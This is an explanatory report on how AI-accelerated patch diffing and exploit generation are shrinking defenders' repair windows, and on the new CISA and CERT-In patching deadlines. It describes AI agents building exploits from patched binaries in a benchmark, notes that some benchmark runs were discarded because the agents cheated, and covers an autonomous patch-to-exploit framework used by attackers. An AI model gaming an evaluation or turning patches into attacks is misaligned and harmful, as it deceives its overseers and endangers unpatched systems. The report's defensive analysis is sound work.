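# How AI-accelerated attacks push defenders to automate, and the risks that follow

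## How software flaws are attacked and repaired

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use to gain access or cause harm. An exploit is code or a method that uses a vulnerability to attack a system. Suppliers release patches, which are changes to installed software that remove vulnerabilities or other faults. A patch has no effect until whoever runs the software installs it. That can take hours, weeks or sometimes years, and attackers use that time to attack unpatched systems.

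Many now argue that artificial intelligence has made the gap more dangerous. AI helps attackers turn a published flaw into a working attack faster, so governments shorten the time they allow for repairs, in some cases to three days or even 12 hours. People cannot test and approve every patch at that pace, so organisations hand the work to automatic systems. Automation then causes new failures, because an update that nobody checked can break or infect thousands of machines at once. Each step in this argument depends on the one before it and needs its own evidence.

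Officials already act on the early part of this argument, though they state it tentatively. In June 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency set new repair deadlines for federal agencies and wrote that AI "may further narrow" the time between a patch's release and an attack (CISA, 2026). Agencies must start working to those deadlines on 7 December 2026, according to FedRAMP, the US programme that vets cloud services for government use.

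Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, expects AI tools to uncover large numbers of hidden flaws in quick succession, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. New Zealand's NCSC takes a similar view in *Frontier AI* (2026), its guidance for network defenders. Defenders would then have more patches to install, and faster attacks leave them less time for each one.

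### One flaw, from report to attack

React is a library of ready-made code that many websites use to build their pages. On 29 November 2025 Lachlan Davidson reported a flaw in it, which security researchers call React2Shell, to Meta, the company that created React. Without logging in, an attacker could send a specially built request to a web server running certain React components and make the server run the attacker's code. The flaw scored 10.0 for severity, the top of the standard scale (React, 2025). Meta's security researchers confirmed it on 30 November. The React team had a fix on 1 December, validated it with hosting companies and other projects, and released it on 3 December (React, 2025).

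Those who knew about the flaw deliberately kept it quiet until 3 December. Researchers and suppliers commonly agree on an embargo, a period in which nobody publishes the flaw while the supplier prepares a fix. The release came with a public identifier, CVE-2025-55182. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, an international programme that numbers each publicly disclosed vulnerability so that suppliers, governments and customers can be sure they mean the same flaw. CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) explains that the bodies that assign these numbers are often suppliers. Meta submitted the record for React2Shell.

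Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, saw the first scanning and attack attempts within hours of the disclosure, according to its *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief*. JPCERT/CC, which coordinates responses to computer attacks in Japan, describes what happened to one unpatched server in *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026). On the afternoon of 5 December, someone installed cryptocurrency-mining software on it. Over the next day, other attackers added several backdoors, which are hidden means of getting back in. On 7 December, one of them replaced the website with a warning, in four languages, that the owner should patch immediately. The owner learned of the attacks that evening from a user who had seen the defaced page. The server's logs contained suspicious requests from more than 100 addresses.

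By then, a patch would have closed the flaw but left the backdoors in place. JPCERT/CC therefore advises organisations to patch and also to look for signs of an earlier break-in, and the CISA directive of June 2026 requires the same check in certain cases.

### Zero-days, n-days and the time between

React2Shell was an n-day, a vulnerability that has a public patch but remains open on systems that have not installed it. A zero-day is attacked before a patch is publicly available. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, a report for Google's threat intelligence group, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 zero-days exploited in 2025. One was in Oracle's E-Business Suite, which companies use to run their finances and operations. Extortionists were exploiting the flaw by 9 August, weeks before Oracle had a patch.

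A patching deadline can shorten the life of an n-day, but it cannot help against a zero-day until the supplier releases a fix. The delay is sometimes the supplier's rather than the customer's. *Aftershock* (2026) took 17 flaws in Linux, the system underneath Android, that its researchers had shown to be exploitable, and checked when fixes reached Google's Pixel phones. In the eight cases where a fix had arrived on a particular phone model, the median wait after public disclosure was about 150 days. Nine more cases were still unfixed in the last release the researchers examined, so the owners of those phones had no patch to install.

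Time to exploit is the number of days from a patch's release to the first known attack, and it is negative when the attack comes first. It was zero for React2Shell and minus several weeks for the Oracle flaw.

The word "known" matters in that definition because the first attack often has no reliable date. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, gathered 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of real attacks and found a dated patch for only 15.7% of them. For 2,401, the earliest recorded attack date was the day a catalogue listed the flaw, which can be long after the first attack. They also measure time to exploit from the first sign that anyone knew of the flaw, so their figures are not comparable with those measured from the patch. Averages in this field are based on the minority of flaws with good dates, and they change with the choice of starting point.

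The best known of these catalogues is CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* gives three conditions for listing a flaw: it has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence that someone has used it in a real attack, and there is a clear remedy. Failed attacks count, even against decoy machines, but scanning and published proofs of concept (code that shows an attack would work) do not.

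The catalogue is small enough for governments to attach tight deadlines to it. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy counted 1,766 entries from it against 418,263 CVE records, or fewer than one in 200. CISA added React2Shell on 5 December, two days after the attacks began, and gave federal agencies until 26 December to deal with it. Four days later it brought the deadline forward to 12 December, according to *CVE-2025-55182* (2025), the flaw's entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD).

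Remediation means removing a vulnerability, usually by patching, or taking the affected system out of use. Mitigation blocks or limits an attack while the vulnerability remains. In *Critical Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in React Server Components (CVE-2025-55182)*, the Bangladeshi government's response team, BGD e-GOV CIRT, advised those who could not patch React at once to mitigate the flaw by sending web traffic through a firewall with a rule that recognises the attack. The React team told users not to depend on such measures. Under FedRAMP's rules, however, a cloud provider is exempt from full remediation once it has mitigated a flaw so that attackers can no longer reach it from the internet or exploit it automatically.

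### Why a patch also helps attackers

A supplier has to send customers a repair to fix their machines, and attackers receive it too. Attackers can then compare the old and new versions of the program and look for the flaw in the parts that changed.

Comparing the old and new versions of a program can reveal a flaw even when the supplier keeps its source code secret. In *Patch2Vuln* (2026), an AI agent was given only the two versions of a packaged program and had to locate the security change, then work out what unsafe behaviour it removed and what kind of input reaches that code. The comparison is even easier with open-source software. React withheld the details of its flaw until the rollout was complete, but the corrected code was public, and on the day of release Schaumann (2025), in *CVE-2025-55182*, posted a link to the exact change on a public security mailing list.

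Even when a fix reveals where a flaw was, *PoCEvolve* (2026) points out that it does not necessarily show how to trigger the flaw, because that depends on the surrounding program. Someone has to work out which input reaches the flaw and in what form. This work used to give defenders some of their time, but AI can take it over. The *PoCEvolve* system uses language models to reconstruct a description of the flaw from the fix and then write candidate demonstrations, at an average cost of 3 to 25 US cents for each vulnerability it tried.

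Defenders, meanwhile, may not know they need to act. Many developers depend on warnings from GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code and reviews those warnings before treating them as confirmed. *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline* (2026) describes the interval between a patch and its review as a race, with attackers working on an exploit while reviewers work on the warning. Many systems probably stay unpatched during this time because no alert has gone out.

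A prominent patch also draws researchers to the code around it. On 11 December 2025, React (2025) disclosed two more flaws, which people found while trying to bypass the first fix. The fix for one of them was incomplete. A company that installed every release promptly had to update three times between 3 and 11 December.

### From release to installation

*Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets out the standard procedure for managing patches. Each step is there to prevent a problem.

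An organisation first has to find the affected machines, including any servers that people have forgotten. This is hard because software contains other software. The faulty React code also came inside Next.js and other popular toolkits, so a company could be running it without having chosen it. Souppaya and Scarfone want automated inventories that update constantly, instead of the older practice of scanning once a month or once a quarter.

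Staff then rank the patches, because there are more than they can install. Ranking keeps them from spending a day on a harmless flaw in an unimportant machine while attackers work on a serious one. They consider how serious the flaw is, any evidence of attacks, and what the organisation would lose if that machine were compromised.

Then someone obtains the patch and checks that it is genuine and unaltered. Because even a genuine patch can break something, staff install it on spare machines to see whether the organisation's own programs still run. This takes time and can still miss problems. Approval and scheduling protect the rest of the business. A machine may be free to restart only during a monthly maintenance window, or the law may require its manufacturer to certify any change.

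Deploying a patch means installing it, and often requires a restart, without which many patches have no effect. Defenders then check that the patch is in place and working. They have to keep checking, because an attacker can uninstall a patch, and restoring a backup can bring back the old version unnoticed. Watching how the software behaves may also reveal that a patch was itself malicious.

Software can do much of this quickly, but testing and approval most often wait for a person, so a shorter deadline puts the most pressure on them. Souppaya and Scarfone note that faster deployment gives attackers less time but raises the risk of an outage, while more testing does the reverse. They lean towards faster deployment, arguing that an organisation can plan for disruption from a patch but has little control over disruption from a break-in.

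They add that organisations which postpone routine patches make emergencies worse, since an urgent patch may require installing all the earlier ones first. They also concluded in 2022 that no organisation could keep up without automation. The pressure to automate therefore predates the current worry about AI, and AI is not its only cause.

### Automatic patching, staged rollout and rollback

Automatic patching means installing updates without a person approving each one, as phones often do overnight. This removes the wait for approval, but it also removes a check on each update unless something replaces the human reviewer.

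The usual replacement is a staged rollout, which sends an update to a small group of machines first and widens only if they keep working properly. Souppaya and Scarfone call these first machines canaries. For a large routine update, they suggest a few days with technically skilled staff, then a few weeks with volunteers across the organisation. In an emergency, the canary stage may last from a few minutes to a few hours. A stage that short will catch an update that crashes machines immediately but will probably miss one that corrupts a month-end report. It also catches little if the first machines are unlike the rest.

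Rollback means returning to the earlier version when an update goes wrong, by uninstalling the patch, reinstalling the old software or restoring a backup. Rolling back a security patch also brings the vulnerability back, so while attackers are already trying to exploit it, the organisation has to find a mitigation to use until a corrected patch arrives.

Staged rollout and rollback were developed for ordinary software updates, which change the program itself and might come once a month. Security products such as antivirus programs and firewalls also rely on files of rules or other content that describe what attacks look like, and suppliers may send new ones many times a day. These files don't change the program's code, but they change what it blocks, and a bad one can do as much damage as a bad patch. Suppliers often send them to every customer at once so that they arrive before the attack,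 and a company that stages its software updates carefully may have no control over them. The firewall rules against React2Shell were of this kind. When a supplier applies a protection everywhere at once, a fault in it can affect every customer. Cloudflare's rush to block the React attacks caused a widespread outage, according to Security Boulevard's *Cloudflare Forces Widespread Outage to Mitigate Exploitation of Maximum Severity Vulnerability* (2025).

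## How much time AI has taken from defenders

Cloudflare hurried out its React protection because attackers had started within hours of the patch. Attackers used to be slower. Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins, estimated that in 2018 they took an average of 63 days to exploit a flaw after its patch came out. It estimated that in 2024 exploitation began an average of one day before the patch. *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's annual review of its investigations, estimates that in 2025 it began an average of seven days before (Kutscher, 2026).

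Most of the fall in those three numbers has causes other than AI, and other evidence measures AI's effect better.

### What a negative average means

A few long-running zero-days, like the Oracle flaw that extortionists used for weeks, can pull the mean down to minus seven days even if attackers exploit most flaws after the patch. Suppose they exploit eight flaws ten days after the patch and two flaws 75 days before it. The mean is minus seven days, yet customers had ten days to patch eight of the ten flaws.

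Zero-days also made up about eight of the 10.5 flaws that attackers newly exploited in an average month of 2025, according to Google's analysts, whose count is reported in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026). If Mandiant's sample was similar, its mean would be near or below zero almost regardless of how quickly attackers exploited the rest. The mean could also drop simply because attackers kept their zero-days secret for longer.

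Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, so their number has not risen steadily either. The yearly mean times to exploit therefore cannot show on their own how much faster attackers have become at exploiting patched flaws, which is the part of the problem a patching deadline can affect. After a zero-day, a deadline helps only against attackers who arrive once the patch is out, but for a widely used product these later attackers may far outnumber the first ones.

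The dates fit AI badly too. Of the 70 days between the 2018 and 2025 estimates, 64 had gone by 2024. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which AI directly caused breaches, and he puts the vast majority of successful intrusions down to human and systemic failures. Exploits opened the way in 32% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated, more than any other method, but that leaves two-thirds in which attackers got in by other means, such as phone calls that tricked staff. (The same review has a much-quoted figure of 22 seconds, but that is how quickly one criminal group hands a victim over to another.)

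### Counting from publication instead

VulnCheck, a company that keeps its own catalogue of exploited flaws, measures the time from the publication of a flaw's CVE record to the first evidence of an attack. In its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the median was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. This is far from minus seven days, but VulnCheck's catalogue includes many flaws that were already years old when someone first attacked them, and a few extreme cases barely change a median, while they can shift a mean considerably.

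VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its catalogue in the first half of 2026. Their timing was as follows.

| First evidence of an attack | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 116 | 23.4% |
| 1 to 31 days after | 75 | 15.2% |
| 32 to 365 days after | 156 | 31.5% |
| More than a year after | 148 | 29.9% |

In three cases out of five, the first sign of an attack came more than a month after the flaw was published. An organisation that installed patches every month would have fixed those flaws before the attacks, provided that a patch existed and the recorded date of the attack is close to the true one. The recorded dates are doubtful, since Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found that many are only the day a catalogue listed the flaw.

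Some of the drop in the median from 120 days to 80 may be due to faster attacks, but the number of flaws that attackers reached early hardly changed. About 200 flaws had evidence of attacks within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, compared with 194 and 196 in VulnCheck's comparable counts for 2025 and 2024. A median can fall without anyone attacking new flaws sooner if the mix of flaws changes, for example because attackers exploit fewer old ones.

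VulnCheck is also the origin of a popular claim that 28.3% of vulnerabilities are exploited within 24 hours. The figure is a share of exploited flaws, not of all published flaws. In the first quarter of 2025, VulnCheck listed 159 flaws as newly exploited and found evidence of an attack within a day of publication for 45 of them. In the nearest later equivalents, which count attacks on or before publication day, the share fell from 28.93% for 2025 as a whole to 23.43% for the first half of 2026, while AI tools were improving fast. The number of newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 was only 1.4% of the number published. On these figures, attackers exploited roughly one published flaw in 300 on or before the day of publication.

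The claim that attackers now need only "ten hours" needs the same check. It means little unless readers know when the count starts and which flaws it includes, because an average over flaws that attackers exploited quickly will always be short.

### Turning patches into exploits in the laboratory

*CYBERBINGYM* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) directly tested what AI agents can do, which counts of past attacks cannot show. Agents are systems that plan and carry out many steps with software tools. The 100 tasks came from real past flaws in 53 widely used open-source projects. For each task, the agent received the old and patched versions of a program in compiled form, which is how customers get most commercial software. It had no source code or description of the flaw, much like an attacker who has just downloaded a security update.

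The researchers scored recovering a flaw separately from exploiting a program. An agent recovered a flaw if it produced an input that made the old version fail but not the patched one. It exploited a program if it broke into a running copy of the old version and retrieved a secret. The researchers read the logs of apparent successes and threw out any in which the agent had cheated.

OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6, did best, recovering 88 of the flaws and exploiting 20 of the programs. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 recovered 85 and exploited six, and Kimi Code with Kimi K3 recovered 64 and exploited none. An average Codex task took about two hours and cost $28. Counting the failures, each working exploit cost about $140. Wijayadi and colleagues note that this kind of work traditionally took considerable expertise and often days or weeks of analysis.

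Codex attempted 20 of the tasks both with and without the patched version, to test how much the patch itself helped. It exploited five programs with the patch and two without, a difference that could easily be luck. The difference in finding flaws is less likely to be luck, since Codex found 18 with the patch and 11 without. It also spent less money with the patch. The logs show that in 17 of the 26 successful attempts across all three agents, comparing the program with its patched version led the agent to the flaw it exploited.

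Suppliers often hold back a description of a flaw to give customers time, as the React team did. This may gain little time against the best agent. On 50 tasks, Codex exploited 12 programs without a description of the flaw and 10 with one. Repeated attempts helped a good deal, and attackers can make as many as their budget allows. On 20 tasks, a single attempt succeeded about 12% of the time, and at least one of three attempts succeeded 25% of the time.

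Some defences still worked. The researchers took the 20 programs that Codex had exploited and rebuilt them with standard hardening, which makes memory errors difficult to turn into a break-in. Codex still found 15 of the flaws but exploited only two of the programs. Part of that drop comes from ordinary variation between runs and from technical failures, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of hardening. Even so, an exploitation rate of 20% is probably too high an estimate for well-protected software.

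The test also covers only errors in how programs handle memory, which leaves out most flaws in web applications. The researchers had special access to the models with the suppliers' safeguards switched off, so an ordinary customer would meet more refusals. Because all the flaws were old, the results don't show how soon a real attack would follow a new patch. They do show that a patch alone, even in compiled form, can be enough for an AI agent to build a working attack, at a price many criminals could afford. *PoCEvolve* offers similar evidence for open-source fixes, though it aimed only to demonstrate flaws.

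### What Google has seen in real attacks

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) does show exploitation rising in 2026. Attackers exploited 141 newly disclosed flaws from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to a news story in The Record (Greig, 2026). The monthly average rose from 10.5 to 18.

Zero-days account for less than half of that rise. They went from eight a month to 11, although August alone had 22. The rest were n-days, which went from about 2.5 a month to about seven. That is a small number of flaws, but it matters most for deadlines.

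The analysts write that one "possible" explanation is that attackers find it easier or more efficient to have AI analyse patches and published exploit code than to look for new zero-days. But the supply of flaws also grew. Suppliers and researchers disclosed 5,045 in January and 10,740 in August. The number Google rates as high-risk, which attackers can exploit reliably and on a wide scale, rose from 131 to 350 a month, according to *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026). With so many more high-risk flaws to exploit, n-day attacks could have more than doubled even if no attacker worked any faster.

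Individual cases are better evidence of what AI did. In early September Google said it had not seen a fully autonomous attack chain used against real targets. By 16 November it had seen one, which it described in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Its analysts had found an exposed server running a framework called exploit_agent (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). The framework continuously compared the code of popular web applications before and after each patch. When it identified a likely flaw, it drafted an exploit and launched it without waiting for a person. The server also held data from victims, and the operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

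The operator had connected the framework to several AI models, some of which ran on local machines. A supplier can cut off a customer who misuses its model, but it cannot stop an attacker from using a model that runs on the attacker's own computers.

*Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) quotes a comment in the framework's settings that calls it a "pilot". One pilot is enough to prove that attackers can get from a patch to an attack without a person involved, but it doesn't show how often they do so or how quickly the attacks follow a patch.

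The flaws in PaperCut, a system for managing office printers, show the timing more clearly. Attackers exploited two of them together as zero-days in late August 2026. Within a day of disclosure, security researchers and the security company Huntress had used language models to write their own working exploits. Four days after disclosure, a separate campaign began that hit hundreds of organisations, and its operators are thought to have used AI to build their exploits. Riley reports that in one case they went from a first foothold to control of the victim's whole network within minutes. Although the flaws began as zero-days, a deadline could have helped, because this campaign came after disclosure and reached far more victims than most zero-day attacks do.

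Four days is not especially fast, though. Attackers were exploiting the React2Shell flaw within hours of its disclosure in December 2025, with no sign that AI was essential. AI may let more people attack that quickly and make more flaws worth their effort.

Other attackers use AI for parts of an intrusion. Some of the automated tools that security professionals use to test their clients' defences now run on AI agents and are free to download. According to Markovic, the FBI warned on 13 November 2026 that attackers had been using one of these tools, ARTEX, since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare, energy and other sectors. Google Threat Intelligence Group had already published guidance on such tools in *ARTEX and Friends* (2026). A group attacking the US aerospace sector used a similar tool called CAIRN. The tools can find and exploit simple flaws and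 change approach when something fails. They also leave a lot of traces, but Google's analysts expect later versions to be stealthier.

Attackers often still do important parts of the work themselves. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tracked a Chinese-speaking attacker who had an AI agent find targets, gather exploit tools and start attacks without human help, but the confirmed damage came from the attacker's manual work. Google's analysts also describe many AI-written exploits "that are claimed to work but don't", which waste the time of defenders who have to check them. Google says it also found what it believes was the first zero-day exploit developed with AI, and that its discovery may have stopped a planned mass attack.

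### Do attackers use the flaws that AI finds?

AI also finds previously unknown flaws, each of which eventually needs a patch. VulnCheck found that attackers had used 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 flaws that public lists credit to AI-assisted discovery, about the same as the 1.4% rate for flaws in general. VulnCheck thinks the data so far suggest that people have overhyped AI-assisted discovery.

VulnCheck is similarly sceptical of Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 with a warning that AI-assisted vulnerability discovery could help attackers hijack systems and steal data. Anthropic reported 23,019 findings from its Claude models. VulnCheck could match only 126 of them to published CVE records, and only one of those to a real attack. Anthropic's public ledger had stayed at 1,611 entries since its launch in May, although more than 150 findings had passed the disclosure deadline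 in the company's policy.

These counts are evidence against the idea that AI discovery has already set off a wave of attacks, but they have less to do with the shrinking time defenders have to respond. VulnCheck classified flaws by who found them, whereas a defender's time depends on how quickly someone builds an exploit, whoever found the flaw. A flaw that a person found and an attacker used AI to exploit would not be among the 14. VulnCheck's data stop at the end of June, before the attacks with ARTEX and exploit_agent came to light. VulnCheck also warns that evidence of exploitation often surfaces long after publication.

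The small number of CVE records for Glasswing could mean that many findings were trivial or wrong, that suppliers have yet to fix the flaws, or that Anthropic has yet to release the findings. CVE numbers are a poor count of repairs in any case. Mozilla alone reported fixing 271 flaws in Firefox found by Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, according to Recorded Future (2026), a company that sells information about cyber threats. If most of the 23,019 findings are real, they would equal about two months of all disclosures at the August rate.

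Google found that AI-discovered flaws are more serious on average. Half of the AI-discovered flaws it identified could let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, compared with 26% of other flaws. It also rated 58% of them as medium-risk, compared with 28% of the others. Almost all of the difference is a shift from low risk to medium, since by subtraction only about 3% of either group is high-risk. That may be why attackers have not favoured AI-found flaws. Google thinks the pattern largely reflects where researchers choose to point their agents, and it calls confirmed attacks on AI-found flaws an early indicator, not yet a trend.

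One such attack shows how AI could be used both to find a flaw and to exploit it. An AI research agent from a company called Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, which lets staff control computers from elsewhere. Within four days of disclosure one group was exploiting it, and within seven days five more were doing so. It is not known whether the attackers also used AI, but six groups in a week would be a problem for customers either way.

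### How much of the change is AI's

AI-built exploits and AI-found flaws explain little of the shrinking window up to the end of 2025. Most of the fall in Mandiant's average had happened by 2024, and zero-days dominate what remains of it. The number of flaws was also already growing. CISA reported in September 2026 that submissions to the US National Vulnerability Database rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Evidence from the first half of 2026 is still thin. Recorded Future concluded that most AI-enabled attacks in that period added to existing methods rather than replacing them with fully autonomous ones. Cisco's security research group, Talos (2026), found that the number of known exploited flaws had grown by 13%, fairly little compared with the growth in published flaws. Nearly half of the exploited flaws it tracked dated from 2025 or earlier, so defenders were struggling with old flaws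 as well as fast attackers.

AI's role is easier to see in the second half of 2026. By Google's count, n-day attacks more than doubled, while researchers built exploits with AI in a day and one operator automated the whole path from patch to attack. AI probably contributed to the rise in attacks, but the near-tripling of high-risk disclosures could account for much of it, and Google says only that an AI effect is possible. AI also found some of the additional flaws disclosed, though it is unclear how many because Google believes that public data undercount AI's discoveries.

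AI has probably taken a modest amount of time from defenders so far, mostly since the summer of 2026 and mostly for flaws in widely used software that attackers can reach over the internet, though no one has measured the loss. The reasons to expect a larger loss are stronger than the evidence of loss so far. In the laboratory, agents already build some exploits from a patch alone in a few hours, and real attackers have begun to run the same process unattended. The case for short repair deadlines depends more on that forecast than on any measured loss of time.

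## What the new repair deadlines require

CISA acted on that forecast on 10 June 2026 by issuing Binding Operational Directive 26-04 (BOD 26-04), a type of order that federal law requires the US government's civilian agencies to follow. It does not cover national security systems or certain military and intelligence systems, according to CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026).

BOD 26-04 replaced two older directives. BOD 19-02, from 2019, dealt with flaws in internet-facing systems. BOD 22-01, from 2021, set up the KEV catalogue. It gave agencies two weeks to fix a recent flaw listed there and six months for an older one, according to *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a guide from Tenable, which sells software for finding vulnerabilities. CISA could set a different date for a particular flaw, as it did for React2Shell, but agencies had to act on every listed flaw, however little harm it could do on a given machine.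 The new directive sorts flaws by risk, shortens the deadlines for the worst and lets agencies put off fixing many others.

CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that CISA linked the directive to an executive order on AI that President Trump signed the week before. The order helps explain the timing, but CISA's power to issue directives comes from an older statute. CISA also cited slow patching, a problem that has little to do with AI. Verizon's annual data breach study found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the catalogue's flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median full fix took 43 days.

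### Four questions and a table

An agency finds its deadline by answering four questions about a flaw and the machine that has it. Each question has two possible answers, which CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* defines. (CERT/CC is a vulnerability research centre at Carnegie Mellon University.)

- Is the machine publicly exposed? Yes, if strangers can reach it over a public network such as the internet.
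- Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate the attack? Yes, if software can reliably do everything from finding targets to running the exploit.
- How much control does the attacker gain? Total, if the exploit gives full control of the software or reveals everything on the system. Otherwise partial.

CISA publishes its answers on catalogue status, automation and control for every CVE number. The agency must work out exposure for itself, so it needs a current list of every machine that outsiders can reach. The 16 combinations of answers lead to these deadlines:

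| Machine exposed? | Attack automatable? | In KEV, total control | In KEV, partial control | Not in KEV, total control | Not in KEV, partial control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3 days + check for break-in | 3 days | 3 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | 3 days + check for break-in | 14 days | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | 3 days + check for break-in | 14 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| No | No | 14 days | 14 days | Next upgrade | Next upgrade |

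A flaw outside the catalogue can still have a three-day deadline if the machine is exposed and an attacker can automate the attack and take total control. This part of the table best fits the worry about AI because the deadline applies even without evidence of an attack. An agency can leave a flaw on an internal machine until the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild if the flaw isn't in the catalogue and attackers can't automate its use, even if it gives them total control.

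Summaries of the table can be wrong. Tenable says every catalogued flaw that gives an attacker total control must be fixed within three days, but the deadline is 14 days when the machine is internal and the attack can't be automated.

When CISA analysed one large agency, only 1% of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA, still expects three-day deadlines to be frequent. Both could be right, because 1% of a very large number of vulnerabilities is still a lot of urgent work.

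The deadlines are in calendar days, according to *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (Satter, 2026). A flaw that CISA lists on a Friday must be fixed by Monday.

A deadline also changes when one of the answers does. Suppose an exposed machine has a flaw with a three-day deadline that is not yet in the catalogue. If the agency takes the machine off the public internet, the deadline becomes 60 days. If CISA then adds the flaw to the catalogue, the deadline returns to three days, and the agency must also check for a break-in. Satter reports that agencies may fix, disable or disconnect vulnerable equipment. According to the table, though, a catalogued flaw of this kind has a three-day deadline whether or not the machine is on the internet, so disconnecting it would not extend the deadline.

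### Two flaws worked through the table

NetScaler Gateway is a Citrix product that companies connect to the internet so that staff can log in from outside. On 30 June 2026, Citrix released a patch for a flaw in it, CVE-2026-8452, which it described as a memory overflow that made the device unstable (ComplianceHub.Wiki, 2026). On that description, the machine was exposed, the flaw was not in the catalogue and an attacker gained only partial control. The table gives 60 days to fix such a flaw, or 14 if attackers can automate the attack. Sixty days from the patch would have ended on 29 August.

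On 14 August the security firm watchTowr Labs showed that an attacker could use the flaw to run code on the device without logging in. That gives the attacker total control, and if the attack can be automated, the deadline drops to three days. Real attacks began soon afterwards. CISA added the flaw to the catalogue on 26 August and set a due date of 29 August, the day the original 60 days would have run out. An agency that used all 60 days could have been open to attack for two weeks. CISA's answers depend on what people know about a flaw at the time, and here the supplier's first description was wrong about the worst that could happen.

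Also on 26 August, CISA catalogued CVE-2015-3246, an eleven-year-old flaw in libuser, a component of Red Hat's version of Linux. An attacker who already has access to a machine can use the flaw to take full control of it. An internal server is not exposed, and the attack is hard to automate because the attacker must first get in some other way. For a catalogued flaw that gives total control under these conditions, the deadline in the table is 14 days, which matches CISA's due date of 9 September.

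The same flaw could have a much shorter deadline on a public web server. The exposure question is about the machine, not the flaw, so the answer for this server is yes. If the attacker's control also counts as total, the table requires a fix within three days and a check for a break-in. CISA's catalogue lists one date for the flaw on all machines, so an agency that relied on the catalogue alone could miss the shorter deadline.

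### The check for an earlier break-in

The directive calls this check "forensic triage". It applies to three of the 16 combinations, all involving catalogued flaws that give attackers total control. Staff look for backdoors like those on the server that JPCERT/CC described.

IANS Research's *Prep for CISA's New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) describes the directive as vague about what the check must include, and expects it to consist mostly of searching logs for known traces of an attack. CISA's separate guidance is more specific. It sets out steps timed from the moment CISA adds the flaw to the catalogue, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington. Within two hours, staff should work out whether the check applies and set up a way to communicate that doesn't depend on systems the attacker may control. Within 24 hours, they should save the data in the machine's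 memory, which disappears when the machine is switched off, and then install the patch. They should analyse the evidence on the second day and write a report on the third.

CISA recommends patching the most dangerous flaws within about a day, well inside the three-day limit. The guidance also creates a problem for automatic patching, because an update that installs itself overnight and restarts the machine could destroy the evidence that staff need for the check.

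### Who must comply, and what happens if they don't

An agency is responsible for all the systems that handle its information, including those that contractors and cloud companies run for it. IANS Research calls this responsibility unusually onerous. The directive doesn't bind the contractors directly unless their contracts include that obligation, but it requires agencies to review those contracts.

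Installing the patch is the default way to comply. Agencies that would have severe difficulty doing so are to contact CISA, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. The alert also notes that CISA's guidance does not address flaws that have no patch.

CISA has little power to punish agencies that miss its deadlines. BOD 22-01 required agencies to report their progress but did not penalise lateness, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. In September 2026 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, concluded that CISA lacked the authority to make agencies carry out its directives fully and on time. That review covered a different directive, on cloud security settings, which had a June 2025 deadline.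 Starks (2026) reports in *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* that 88 of 102 agencies had not put all the required settings in place, and that 78 still had not by February 2026.

CISA can monitor compliance. Agencies must automatically report their progress on fixing catalogued flaws to a central dashboard. They must also unblock the internet addresses CISA uses to scan their systems, because many had been blocking them, according to IANS Research.

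The agencies' 180-day preparation period ends on 7 December 2026, so there are no compliance figures as of early December. But CISA had already begun to set three-day due dates, as the NetScaler case shows. On Tuesday 27 October, *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported another short deadline, for flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. The flaws could let attackers take control of government web servers without a password. It was unclear how many attacks had succeeded.

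### India's 12 hours

India had already published much shorter times. On 25 May 2026 its national computer emergency response team, CERT-In, issued a 38-page blueprint for defending against AI-assisted attacks. Qualys' *CERT-In's AI Vulnerability Blueprint* (2026), from another seller of vulnerability software, lists what CERT-In expects:

- 12 hours for known exploited flaws on internet-facing systems and on an organisation's most valuable systems
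- one day for critical flaws that are exposed to the outside, and for known exploited flaws on internal systems
- three days for critical flaws on high-value internal systems
- five days for high-severity flaws, depending on risk

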